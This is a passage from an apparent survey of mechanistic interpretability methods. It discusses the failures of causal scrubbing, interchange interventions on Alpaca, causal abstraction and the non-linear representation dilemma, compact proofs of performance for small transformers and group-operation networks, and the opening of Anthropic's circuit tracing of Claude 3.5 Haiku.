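The team preferred a more specific hypothesis to the one that scored 91%, so the percentage alone does not rank explanations. The results also do not test what every head computes. Except for the typical and atypical positions, the hypotheses concern only where the induction heads get their information. The scores apply to positions where the current token is one for which induction tends to help, and the recovered share is lower when measured over all tokens.

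### False explanations that pass

A high causal scrubbing score does not prove a hypothesis true, as the method's inventors acknowledged from the start. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) examines this on tiny programs whose workings are known. The method did well on a program that adds four digits in a fixed order. Of the 24 possible orders, those equivalent to the real one scored perfectly, and the others scored worse the further they departed from it.

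It failed on a program that adds up a list of numbers and then wrongly adds 2. The last number in the list is always 1 or −1, and the false hypothesis is that the program ignores it. Replacing it at random has three possible results:

- In half the cases the replacement equals the original, and the error remains 2.
- In a quarter, −1 replaces 1, which cancels the program's mistake and brings the error to 0.
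- In a quarter, 1 replaces −1, and the error grows to 4.

The average is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Such cancellation is more likely when the model performs poorly, because the swaps can then correct its mistakes.

Redwood's researchers constructed a worse case, in which scrubbing makes a model look better than it is. In a guessing game, the model guesses on easy rounds but answers "I don't know" on hard ones, where the reward for a correct answer is larger and the penalty for a mistake is much larger. The false hypothesis is that the model knows the answer on hard rounds. Scrubbing replaces half of its hard-round answers with easy-round guesses, chosen because they match the correct answer, so the scrubbed model scores far higher than the real one.

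A hypothesis can also pass because it is not specific enough. *Practical Pitfalls* describes a program that calculates whether 1/x is less than 1/y, and tests the hypothesis that it calculates whether x is greater than y. The hypothesis passed with zero error because the test inputs were digits from 1 to 9, for which the two comparisons are equivalent. They give opposite answers for x = 2 and y = −1. A perfect score therefore doesn't rule out other mechanisms that behave the same way on the test inputs, even ones that behave differently elsewhere.

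In a subtler example from the bracket experiments, the position-by-position account of head 2.1 first scored 77%. The researchers then made the account more specific by drawing the contributions of different layers at each position from separate strings. A stricter claim should be harder to satisfy, but the score rose to 84%. It rose because the separate draws diluted stray signs of imbalance that the hypothesis didn't explain, so the researchers rejected the gain as illegitimate.

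### The authors' replies

In the discussion under *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, one of the Redwood authors regretted presenting the method as a test of hypotheses. He would rather describe it as a way to derive a strong prediction from a hypothesis. False hypotheses can lead to true predictions, so a successful prediction proves little, but a failed one still counts against the hypothesis. For the same reason, he rejected the complaint that causal scrubbing is too strict a test of a circuit.

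Another reply was that the method cannot tell two sorting algorithms apart if the hypothesis is as vague as a single node labelled "sorts the list". If the hypothesis spells out the steps of one algorithm and the model uses the other, the swaps should reveal the difference.

One remedy discussed for cancellation was to choose the most damaging swaps instead of random ones. In the program that adds 2, always replacing the last number with 1 would raise the average error from 2 to 3, showing that the number matters. One of the post's authors agreed that looking at the worst case would avoid the problem in their main examples, but thought it might be less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is. Redwood had proposed a related scheme in which an adversary adds details to the hypothesis to change its score, but had not solved the case where the adversary's version divides the model in an incompatible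 way.

A simpler remedy is to compare the outputs before and after scrubbing on each input. One reply defended the average loss, arguing that an explanation of why a model performs well should not have to reproduce the model's random noise. This defence is reasonable for explaining average performance, but weaker for explaining why a model gave one particular answer. *Practical Pitfalls* recommends looking at individual inputs.

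### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use causal scrubbing. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists it as an ablation method, and Barez and colleagues name it as one of two popular ways to validate causal claims. The other, interchange interventions, tests whether activity inside the model corresponds to a variable in a simpler account. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), causal scrubbing made ablation by resampling a common alternative to mean ablation.

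Full causal scrubbing is harder to satisfy. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI drew heavily on the method but reported that their circuits were not fully faithful by its standards. They used mean ablation because even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions proved much harder to meet. They argued that the distortions from mean ablation should hurt a circuit's score much more often than help it, and checked separately that ablating the parts they considered relevant destroyed performance. They left full causal scrubbing as a goal for future work.

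## A two-variable account of how Alpaca compares prices

Causal scrubbing swaps activity that a hypothesis treats as equivalent and checks that the model performs as well as before. A researcher can also swap activity that the hypothesis treats as different, work out what the new answer should be, and see whether the model gives it. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran this second test in *Interpretability at Scale* on Alpaca, an instruction-following version of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They claim that Alpaca determines whether a price lies within a range by computing two yes-or-no values and combining them. Two variables are very few for a model of this size, so we should ask when such a short account can be true.

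### Four ways to check a price

The prompt tells Alpaca to say yes only if something costs between two prices, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gives an amount. Wu and colleagues drew the amounts at random from 0.00 to 9.99. They made each range 2.50 to 7.50 dollars wide because Alpaca made too many errors on narrower or wider ones. On ranges of these widths, it was right 85% of the time.

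They compared four accounts of what Alpaca computes on the way to its answer:

- **One boundary:** whether the amount is above the lower bound.
- **Two boundaries:** whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one.
- **Midpoint:** the middle of the range, from which the last step measures the distance to the amount.
- **Bracket:** the two bounds together, as a single item.

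Each account includes a final step that turns these values into "Yes" or "No", and each gives the right answer for every possible prompt. So checking answers alone can't show which account Alpaca uses.

### A swap between two wrong prices

Suppose the range is 1.30 to 8.55 and the amounts are 1.00 and 9.50. Both lie outside the range, for opposite reasons.

| Run | Above lower bound? | Below upper bound? | Answer |
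|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 dollars | no | yes | No |
| 9.50 dollars | yes | no | No |
| 1.00 dollars, with the first value from 9.50 | yes | yes | Yes |

The last row is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching. The researcher patches only the part of the activity that supposedly holds the first value, from a source prompt (9.50) into a base prompt (1.00). If the two-boundary account is right, Alpaca should now answer "Yes". The patch can't have copied that answer from the source prompt, because Alpaca answers "No" to both original prompts. The midpoint and bracket accounts predict "No", because both prompts have the same range and so the variables in those accounts don't change.

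Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the model and the proposed algorithm give the same output:

IIA = (swaps with matching outputs) / (all swaps tested)

To make the swap, the researcher has to know where Alpaca stores the value. At each position the residual stream is a vector of 4,096 numbers, and a variable may be spread over all of them. Wu and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which rotates the vector to describe it along new axes, swaps a block of the new coordinates, and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation until as many swaps as possible give the answer the algorithm predicts. In the earlier version of DAS, researchers had to try different block sizes by hand. The new version, Boundless DAS, also learns the size, and in successful searches each variable took up only 5–10% of the vector.

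The team ran the search in seven of the 32 layers, at every token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt. They ran each search from three random starting points and reported the best result. The rotation alone contains 16.8 million adjustable numbers, and the search tunes them to make the hypothesis succeed, so a high IIA is weak evidence for it without a comparison.

### What the accuracies support

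| Account | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| One boundary | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Two boundaries | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The boundary accounts outscored a random rotation by a much wider margin than the other accounts did. The one-boundary account scored highest. It is compatible with the two-boundary account because it leaves the check against the upper bound inside the final step. Wu and colleagues think the two-boundary score is lower because two variables are harder to align at once. Both scores exceed Alpaca's accuracy of 85%, which can happen when a swap puts the model in a better state than the original prompt did.

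The alignment also generalized to prompts that the search had not used. A rotation found on the range 5.49–8.49 scored 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on the range 2.51–5.51. The IIA for two boundaries was 0.83 both when the researchers added irrelevant text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". With "True" and "False", the alignment got worse mainly in the top layers at the last token, which suggests that Alpaca chooses the word for its answer only at the end.

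As a further control, the team searched the first layer of an untrained LLaMA-7B, which has random weights and can't do the task. IIA ranged from 0% to 69%, while always giving the most frequent answer would score 66%. Some of the alignments simply pushed the model towards saying "yes" or "no", and the team could push it towards "dog" and "give" in the same way. On the new ranges, prefixes and answer words, IIA fell to 0%.

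The two-boundary account still fails on 14% of swaps, and it can't explain Alpaca's mistakes because the algorithm always answers correctly. On 1,000 questions that Alpaca had answered wrongly, the IIA was 0.71. Wu and colleagues contrast this with Alpaca's task accuracy of 0% on them, and suggest that the model uses the same mechanism on these questions but narrowly misses the right answer. The contrast is weaker than it looks, since they chose the questions so that task accuracy would be zero.

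### When a short account is true of a large system

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a general definition of what it takes for an algorithm to be a true simplification of a network. Call the network L and the algorithm H. The condition is:

τ(Solve(L after intervention i)) = Solve(H after intervention ω(i))

"Solve" means running the system and recording the value of every variable. The function τ translates a state of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. The equation requires that intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and then carrying it out in the algorithm. In the price example, patching Alpaca and translating its state gives "above, below, Yes". Setting the algorithm's first variable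 to "above" and running it must give the same values. This must hold for every network intervention that has a counterpart in the algorithm.

The definition puts no limit on the difference in size. Geiger and colleagues show that any translation of this kind that gives each of the algorithm's variables its own set of network parts breaks down into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. They illustrate these with a tiny network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, a and b. It has three middle units:

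P = a − b, or 0 if that is negative

Q = b − a, or 0 if that is negative

R = a + b

output = ½ (P + Q + R)

For inputs 5 and 3, the units have values 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. We can simplify the network by dropping R and connecting the output directly to a and b. We can then merge P and Q into one variable and reduce it to yes if a is at least as large as b, and no otherwise. The simplified network outputs a if this variable is yes and b if it is no.

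Geiger and colleagues present the result as an abstraction of the original. It gives the right maximum for every pair of numbers, but the last operation discards the size of the difference and keeps only its sign. If we run the network on 10 and 2 but take P and Q from a run on 3 and 5, then P is 0, Q is 2 and R is 12, so the output is 7. The yes-or-no version outputs 2, while the version before the last operation still outputs 7 because it keeps the size. A summary can therefore give the right output for every ordinary input and still misdescribe what the middle of the network does.

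*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement doesn't show where in the network each variable is represented. To show that, the researcher has to assign each variable a separate set of network parts, as the price study does with its blocks of coordinates.

Exact agreement is usually unrealistic for large models, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the practical goal as approximate abstraction. To measure it, researchers choose how to compare two states, which interventions to test and how often, and how to combine the results into one number. IIA, for example, scores each swap 1 if the final outputs match and 0 if they don't, then averages the scores. Researchers can also report the largest discrepancy instead of the average.

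Like the faithfulness score, IIA is an average that can hide large differences between prompts. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore starts from individual pairs of inputs and looks for groups in which every swap works. Researchers can then state which inputs the account is exact for.

### Which details an explanation can omit

Geiger and colleagues observe that in one sense we already have a complete causal explanation of any neural network, since its weights and activations account for everything it does. But nobody can learn much from that explanation. Philosophers of science have long asked whether a shorter explanation is better or only more convenient.

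In *Depth*, the philosopher Michael Strevens defends leaving details out of explanations. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that a causal influence belongs in an explanation only if it makes a difference to the event. He applies the same reasoning to deliberately false assumptions. For example, Boyle's law states that the pressure of a gas is inversely proportional to its volume, and the usual explanation assumes that the molecules never collide. They do collide, but the gas would obey the law either way, so the false assumption doesn't distort anything that matters to the explanation.

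Extra detail can even mislead. Geiger and colleagues borrow the example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. "It pecked because the target was crimson" is more specific than "because the target was red", but wrongly suggests the bird would have ignored scarlet.

Carl Craver and David Kaplan, who defend mechanistic explanation in biology and neuroscience, argue that more detail improves an explanation only if it is relevant, and that relevance depends on the contrast being explained. They are answering critics who took the mechanistic approach to imply that more detail is always better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver also accepts that a complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have good practical reasons to shorten it. This is consistent with the view that omitting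 a relevant detail for convenience is still a loss.

Both positions give the two-boundary account some support. The comparison with the upper bound explains why Alpaca answered "No" to 9.50 and "Yes" to 3.50, and this explanation can leave out most of the 7 billion parameters. But Alpaca's higher error rate on very narrow ranges must be due to something the account omits. Which details make no difference is also an empirical question. The swaps provide evidence because they change a small block of coordinates, keep the rest fixed, and test whether the answer changes to match the new block.

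Neither defence helps if the explanation keeps the wrong parts. Philosophers distinguish a how-possibly explanation, which describes a way a system could produce its behaviour, from a how-actually explanation, which describes the way it does. All four price accounts are how-possibly explanations. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) draws a similar line between explanations that match a model's outputs and explanations that match its internal steps. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) accepts that a faithful description of the features a model uses can give someone some understanding. On stricter readings, though, explaining the model requires the how-actually account. Interchange interventions are supposed to provide the evidence for moving from a how-possibly explanation to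 a how-actually one.

### Aligning any algorithm with any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this evidence can be worthless. Their argument concerns the alignment map, the function that turns a network's activity into new coordinates before the swap. The Alpaca study used a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one, and Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

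They proved that almost any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
- In every layer, some state exists that would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
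- The network solves the task.

The argument depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces a distinct state in a layer, a sufficiently complicated map can match that state to whatever value the algorithm would have computed for the input. When a swap calls for a new combination of values, the map can translate it into a state that makes the network give the required answer. The map then carries out the algorithm's steps, so the network doesn't have to perform them. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, because the map needs perfect information about the network and its states.

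A proof that such maps exist doesn't show that training can find them, so the team tried to train some. They first took a small three-layer network that had learned, with more than 99% accuracy, to decide whether the first two of four items are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether those two results agree. With linear maps like Alpaca's rotation, the accounts in which the network computes one or both equalities scored much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which would suggest that the information is harder to reach there. With a non-linear map, itself a small neural network, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables had depended on the map. The most complex map still reached more than 80% in a network with random weights.

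By contrast, a third algorithm, which copies the first item and does everything else in one step, scored about 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was too small, since further tests suggested that the network does retain the item.

They then turned to name completion, the task from the GPT-2 circuit, using Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet a non-linear map aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect even before training. For the largest model, which started to learn the task around step 3,000, the most complex map gave near-perfect IIA at every stage of training. The theorem doesn't cover untrained models, because it assumes a network that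 can do the task. These results are more damaging in one respect, because the map must have supplied an ability the network lacked.

### Restricting the map

The theorem does not refute the Alpaca study, which allowed only rotations. Sutter and colleagues agree that the theorem does not hold when the map must be linear, and their own linear maps gave more sensible results. On the largest Pythia model, the linear score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only after full training. But linear maps may miss variables that a model stores in another form, and there is growing evidence that some models do this. Wu and colleagues also warn that a failed search doesn't prove a variable is absent. The dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper is that assuming linearity can lead a researcher to overlook part of the mechanism, while dropping the assumption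 risks finding mechanisms that aren't there.

A linear map does not guarantee a faithful explanation either. In some of the Pythia experiments, the linear map scored higher on the task than the model. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes linear maps that imitate the variable a researcher is looking for by linking causally unrelated features. In one case, a map that added a linear step to the rotation found a spurious pathway through which the subject's gender controlled whether the verb was singular or plural.

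Testing the map on new kinds of input helps to expose such cases. In the name experiments, the non-linear map did well on new sentences with familiar names, but IIA was low when the names had not appeared in training. The map had therefore learned something about particular names, not a general rule about word order. The Alpaca rotation passed comparable tests with a new range, added text and different answer words, while the alignments in untrained LLaMA failed them. This difference is better evidence for the boundary accounts than the scores of 0.90 and 0.86.

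It still doesn't rule out other accounts that would do as well. Wu and colleagues write that even an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure that may not be the only one, and they tested only four candidates. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) similarly treat alignment as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a model implements an algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines the problem of competing explanations directly.

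Sutter and colleagues recommend using a linear map if there is reason to think the features are linear, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers had the same argument about how complex to make probes, small programs that try to read a concept from a model's activity, and never settled it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the theorem to an even older worry in philosophy, that with a contrived enough translation almost any physical system can count as carrying out any computation. Philosophers had hoped to block this by requiring the system to respond correctly to interventions, but the theorem shows that this requirement is too weak if the translation is unrestricted. Requiring a simple translation is the obvious remedy, but *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists how to measure simplicity among the field's open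 questions.

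## Small networks whose explanations were turned into proofs

One way to measure the simplicity of an explanation is to turn it into a mathematical proof and see how long the proof is. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy for a particular model. By this measure, an explanation is better when its proof is shorter and the guaranteed accuracy is closer to the model's real accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* presents the method as a way to score causal explanations from any source on both accuracy and simplicity.

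Both measures are necessary. A guarantee of at least 0% accuracy is always true and takes no work to prove, while running the model on every possible input gives its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works. An explanation is valuable when it gives a useful guarantee with much less work than testing every input.

To build a proof, the researchers write a program that takes a model's weights and returns a number, then prove that, for any model, this number never exceeds the true accuracy. The full proof is this argument plus a record of the program's run. A false explanation can lower the guaranteed accuracy but can't make the guarantee false, because the program gives the unexplained parts of the model the values that would most reduce its accuracy. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation.

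### The largest of four numbers

The transformers in this study have a single attention head and no MLP layers. Their inputs are sequences of four numbers from 0 to 63, which makes 16.8 million possible sequences. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, and the models' accuracy averaged 99.92%.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number receives by about 3.4, so in the sequence 12, 40, 7, 23 almost all the attention goes to 40. Copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

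The brute-force proof uses none of this and runs the model on every sequence. Another proof needs less computation because it uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. For 12, 40, 7, 23, it checks simpler sequences that keep the largest number and the last one but contain at most one other number, such as 12, 40, 12, 23 and 7, 40, 7, 23. If the model answers 40 on all of these, it must also answer 40 on the original, because a mixture of 12 and 7 can't distort the output more than the worse of the two would alone. The computation grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

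They shortened the proof further by avoiding a loop over three numbers at once. The attention a number receives barely depends on the last number in the sequence, so they could group all numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst case for the group. They also worked out the worst case for different parts of the model separately and added the results.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
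|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 (141 trillion) | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.31% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, with cruder sums | 2^21 (2 million) | 34.9% | 2^13 |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less work than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Cutting the work by another factor of 16 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. The models' actual accuracy doesn't change, but the shorter proofs fail to rule out mistakes on more of the inputs.

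The last two rows differ only in how the researchers add up worst cases. Suppose the model's margin of safety is f(y) + g(y, z), where y is 1 or 2:

| y | f | g, depending on z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 or 11 |
| 2 | 10 | −1 or 1 |

The real minimum is 9 for either value of y. Adding the lowest f to the lowest g gives 0 − 1 = −1, because it combines f from one row with g from the other. Gross and colleagues instead added the average of g for each y to f and subtracted it from g. The new f is 10 in both rows, the new g is never below −1, and the bound is 10 − 1 = 9. On the real models, this step raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

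The unexplained dimensions are the numbers a researcher would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour completely, assuming the structure used in the proof is right. For brute force, these are the 64 logits for each of the 16.8 million sequences, or about a billion numbers. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and those that left fewer dimensions unexplained tended to give shorter proofs.

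The guarantee also depended on how accurate the explanation was. Some of the shortest proofs treat the head's attention scores as depending only on the size of each number. In models where this was closer to the truth, a proof of the same length gave a higher guarantee. The researchers could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, because they did not know how the head copies 64 numbers using vectors of only 32 dimensions. They had to multiply out the matrices and check that it does.

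### Small errors that add up

Every simplification leaves small errors that look like noise. Gross and colleagues call these errors structureless when they follow no pattern that an explanation could use. For example, the simplified attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Simplifying the final product introduces only a small error, but simplifying each matrix first and assuming the errors combine in the worst possible way gives an error bound orders of magnitude too large, which makes the guarantee worthless.

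The bound is so much larger than the real error because a proof can't rely on cancellation without a reason for it. If a hundred leftover contributions are each +1 or −1 at random, their sum is typically around 10 in size. Someone who doesn't know the signs has to allow for 100. Errors can also grow from layer to layer. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which tries to derive such proofs automatically, uses this rule:

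error bound after a layer = K × (error bound before it) + new error in the layer

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K were 2 and each layer added an error of 0.01, the bound would exceed 40 after 12 layers, even if the real errors mostly cancelled out.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why the noise in a network stays small. If so, even a good explanation of a deep network may not lead to a short proof. They suggest that researchers might settle for estimates of the typical case instead of guarantees about the worst case. Activity that nobody can interpret is a similar problem for diagrams of large language models, some of which group it into "error nodes".

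### Three explanations of the same networks

Proofs have also helped with a disagreement about small networks that combine permutations. A permutation is a reordering of some items, and carrying out two in a row gives a third. Every permutation can also be undone, so the permutations of five items form what mathematicians call a group. There are 120 of them, so the network has to learn the answers to 14,400 pairs. The network has a separate embedding for each of the two inputs, one hidden layer of neurons and a logit for each possible answer.

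Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that these networks work by multiplying matrices. Mathematicians can assign each permutation a matrix so that multiplying two matrices has the same effect as combining the permutations. This assignment is called a representation. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the two matrices, multiplies them and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Adding hours on a 12-hour clock is a simpler case, in which each matrix is a rotation. For five hours plus nine, the logit for answer c is

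2 cos(30° × (5 + 9 − c))

This is largest at c = 2, where the angle is a full turn.

In the network they examined most closely, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and keeping only that part reduced the loss by 70%. When they removed the product of the main representation's matrices from the hidden layer, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. They reported that all their networks, trained on seven groups, used a version of this algorithm.

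Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network on permutations of five and six items and came to a different conclusion. They found that the neurons sort permutations into classes called cosets, such as all the permutations that put a certain item in a certain position. Their simplest example uses the fact that every permutation is either even or odd, depending on how many swaps it takes. A neuron receives +1 for an even permutation on the left and −1 for an odd one, with the signs reversed on the right:

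| Left | Right | Sum | Neuron's output | Combined permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 0 | 0 | Even |
| Even | Odd | 2 | 2 | Odd |
| Odd | Even | −2 | 0 | Odd |
| Odd | Odd | 0 | 0 | Even |

The neuron sets negative sums to zero, so it misses one of the two odd cases. The network needs another neuron with the opposite signs to detect that case. Neurons for other cosets work similarly, and together they single out the answer.

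Stander and colleagues tested this by intervening on 128 networks. If the answer depends only on whether the two sides cancel, reversing the sign of both should not affect accuracy, but reversing only one should make the answers wrong. Accuracy was 100% with both signs reversed and 0% with one reversed. They also made the neurons output the absolute value of the sum, so that −2 became 2 and one neuron could detect both odd cases. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to less than 10⁻¹², which they said the matrix account does not predict. Apart from the even-or-odd case, they found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices. They also showed that counting shared cosets would produce the pattern Chughtai and colleagues had seen in the logits.

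Both accounts were incomplete. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, accept that the neurons have the properties both teams described. But the matrix account doesn't explain how the neurons do the multiplication, and the coset account leaves out which values a neuron should assign to its cosets and how its output should affect the logits.

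In their own account, the matrices permute a small set of points. With four items, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and each permutation rearranges the corners while moving the tetrahedron onto itself. With five items, there can be five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. The network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points, and their combined output is highest for the right answer. Chughtai and colleagues had been puzzled to find that networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. This account explains the difference, because the common one needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one needs 100.

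### Comparing the explanations by their guarantees

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues turn an explanation into a proof by building an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. They calculate the margin between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong one in this network, then work out how far the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is 10 and the difference can't exceed 3, the real network must be right. If the difference could be as large as 12, the input counts as a failure, even if the real network gets it right.

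In the account based on points, the margin is the same for every pair of permutations, so one run of the idealised network is enough to find it. The team tested the account on 100 networks trained on permutations of five items. Checking every input took 2.20 seconds per network on average and gave the exact accuracy, which averaged 100%. The proof based on points took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 50.4% on average. The coset proof guaranteed 0% for every network.

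Most of the 100 networks were far from the 50.4% average. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 of them and 0% for about half. The researchers examined the failures and found that many of these networks actually departed from the explanation, for example because they lacked neurons for some pairs of points. Among the 55 networks without a known departure, the average guarantee was 91.7%. All 100 networks had the properties described in the two earlier accounts, so checking for those properties would not have revealed the departures.

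A guarantee of 0% does not refute an explanation, however. The coset account is partly right, and the researchers acknowledge that their proof may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions about what it leaves out. Successful interventions, in turn, can support a false explanation. When the team repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where the coset account could not be true, the results went in the same direction. They therefore regard a tight guarantee as strong evidence for an explanation and a failed intervention as strong evidence against one.

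*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out a similar gap in explanations of networks that do modular addition, in which sums wrap around as on a clock. Researchers had described most of these networks in detail but had not explained how the MLP layer produces the required logits. One team had listed the MLP's output for every input, which is exact but does not compress the layer's computation.

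### Can a very large model have a short explanation?

The networks in these studies perform tasks that mathematicians can describe completely in a few lines. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that the approach can work for the largest models. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind may be only a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. They argue that if such a short explanation were possible, the model could probably be far smaller.

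Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that compression loses the unusual cases. Much of a model's complexity handles situations that no simple rule covers, and the risks often lie in those situations. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by tracking every molecule. The essay cites an analysis of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. Researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The essay recommends instead studying and adjusting patterns of activity across many neurons, without trying to trace every step.

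One reply is that researchers rarely try to explain a whole model at once. An account of how Alpaca compares prices can omit what the model has learned about history or French grammar. Such an account can be short without being able to replace the model, so it would not show that the model is needlessly large. The weather comparison is also less damaging than it seems, since mechanistic research often works with attention heads or features, which are larger units than single neurons. *The limited upside of interpretability* makes a related case against detailed explanations, because running a complex system may be the most efficient way to predict it, but concedes that coarser models have a realistic chance of predicting reliably.

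Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, disputes the pessimism about the field's record and writes that its successes are multiplying fast. But the concern about unusual cases remains. Even in the four-number task, which has a one-line solution, the cubic proof could not guarantee the right answer on nearly 5% of inputs. We should not expect a short explanation to do better on tasks with no simple rule.

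### How far proofs had scaled by 2026

Gross and colleagues had to write their proofs by hand for a particular kind of model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* proposes a general method based on a crosscoder, a trained component that describes the activity of several layers with one shared list of features. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method's guarantee was informative only within a single MLP layer and worthless for the model as a whole.

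Much of the error came from features that act on the same neuron at once. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for an average of 30% of a neuron's total input from features. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlap raised this share to 80%, but made its reconstruction of the model's activity about 20% worse.

Other researchers have proved narrower claims. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied interpretable components that researchers use in place of parts of GPT-2. They calculated how far these components could depart from the original parts when words in a sentence are replaced by synonyms. They had to treat each layer separately because the verification software can't yet handle the full model. The possible gap grew in later layers. A direct search for bad cases also found larger gaps there, so the growth was not just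 a result of cautious bounds.

Retraining one stand-in, at layer 6, reduced the guaranteed maximum gap by about 90%. But the researchers could prove that only two or three of its 20 most active features would stay among the top 20 after the synonyms were swapped in. Some of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced.

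*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines whether a finding about one input also holds for nearby inputs. It reports results for layer 1 of GPT-2, but its multi-layer guarantees cover at most four layers, in a synthetic transformer.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, used a solver, a program that checks logical claims exhaustively within set limits, to verify small circuits that close quotation marks and match brackets. For a model the size of GPT-2, he first had to remove a rescaling step and replace the attention heads he kept with short programs. The resulting quotation-mark circuit had three edges and passed the solver's check. On the equivalent bracket task, the extracted circuit matched the model exactly only when it included all 144 heads. Somani concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify".

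## How the explanation of one Claude answer was reduced to a diagram

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, also worked on a modified model, a more readable stand-in they built for the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced how the stand-in arrives at particular answers. One of their examples is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Their one-sentence explanation is that the model gets from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas to Austin. To reach it, they had to reduce the model several times, discarding something different each time.

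Two companion papers describe the work. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method and evaluates it mostly on a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Haiku. Most of the published scores are for the 18-layer model, so they don't apply to the Dallas explanation.

### Features in place of MLP layers

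Many neurons have no single meaning, so Anthropic trained a transcoder, which imitates an MLP layer's computation using features, only a few of which are active at a time. In an ordinary transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and contributes only to that layer's output. Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

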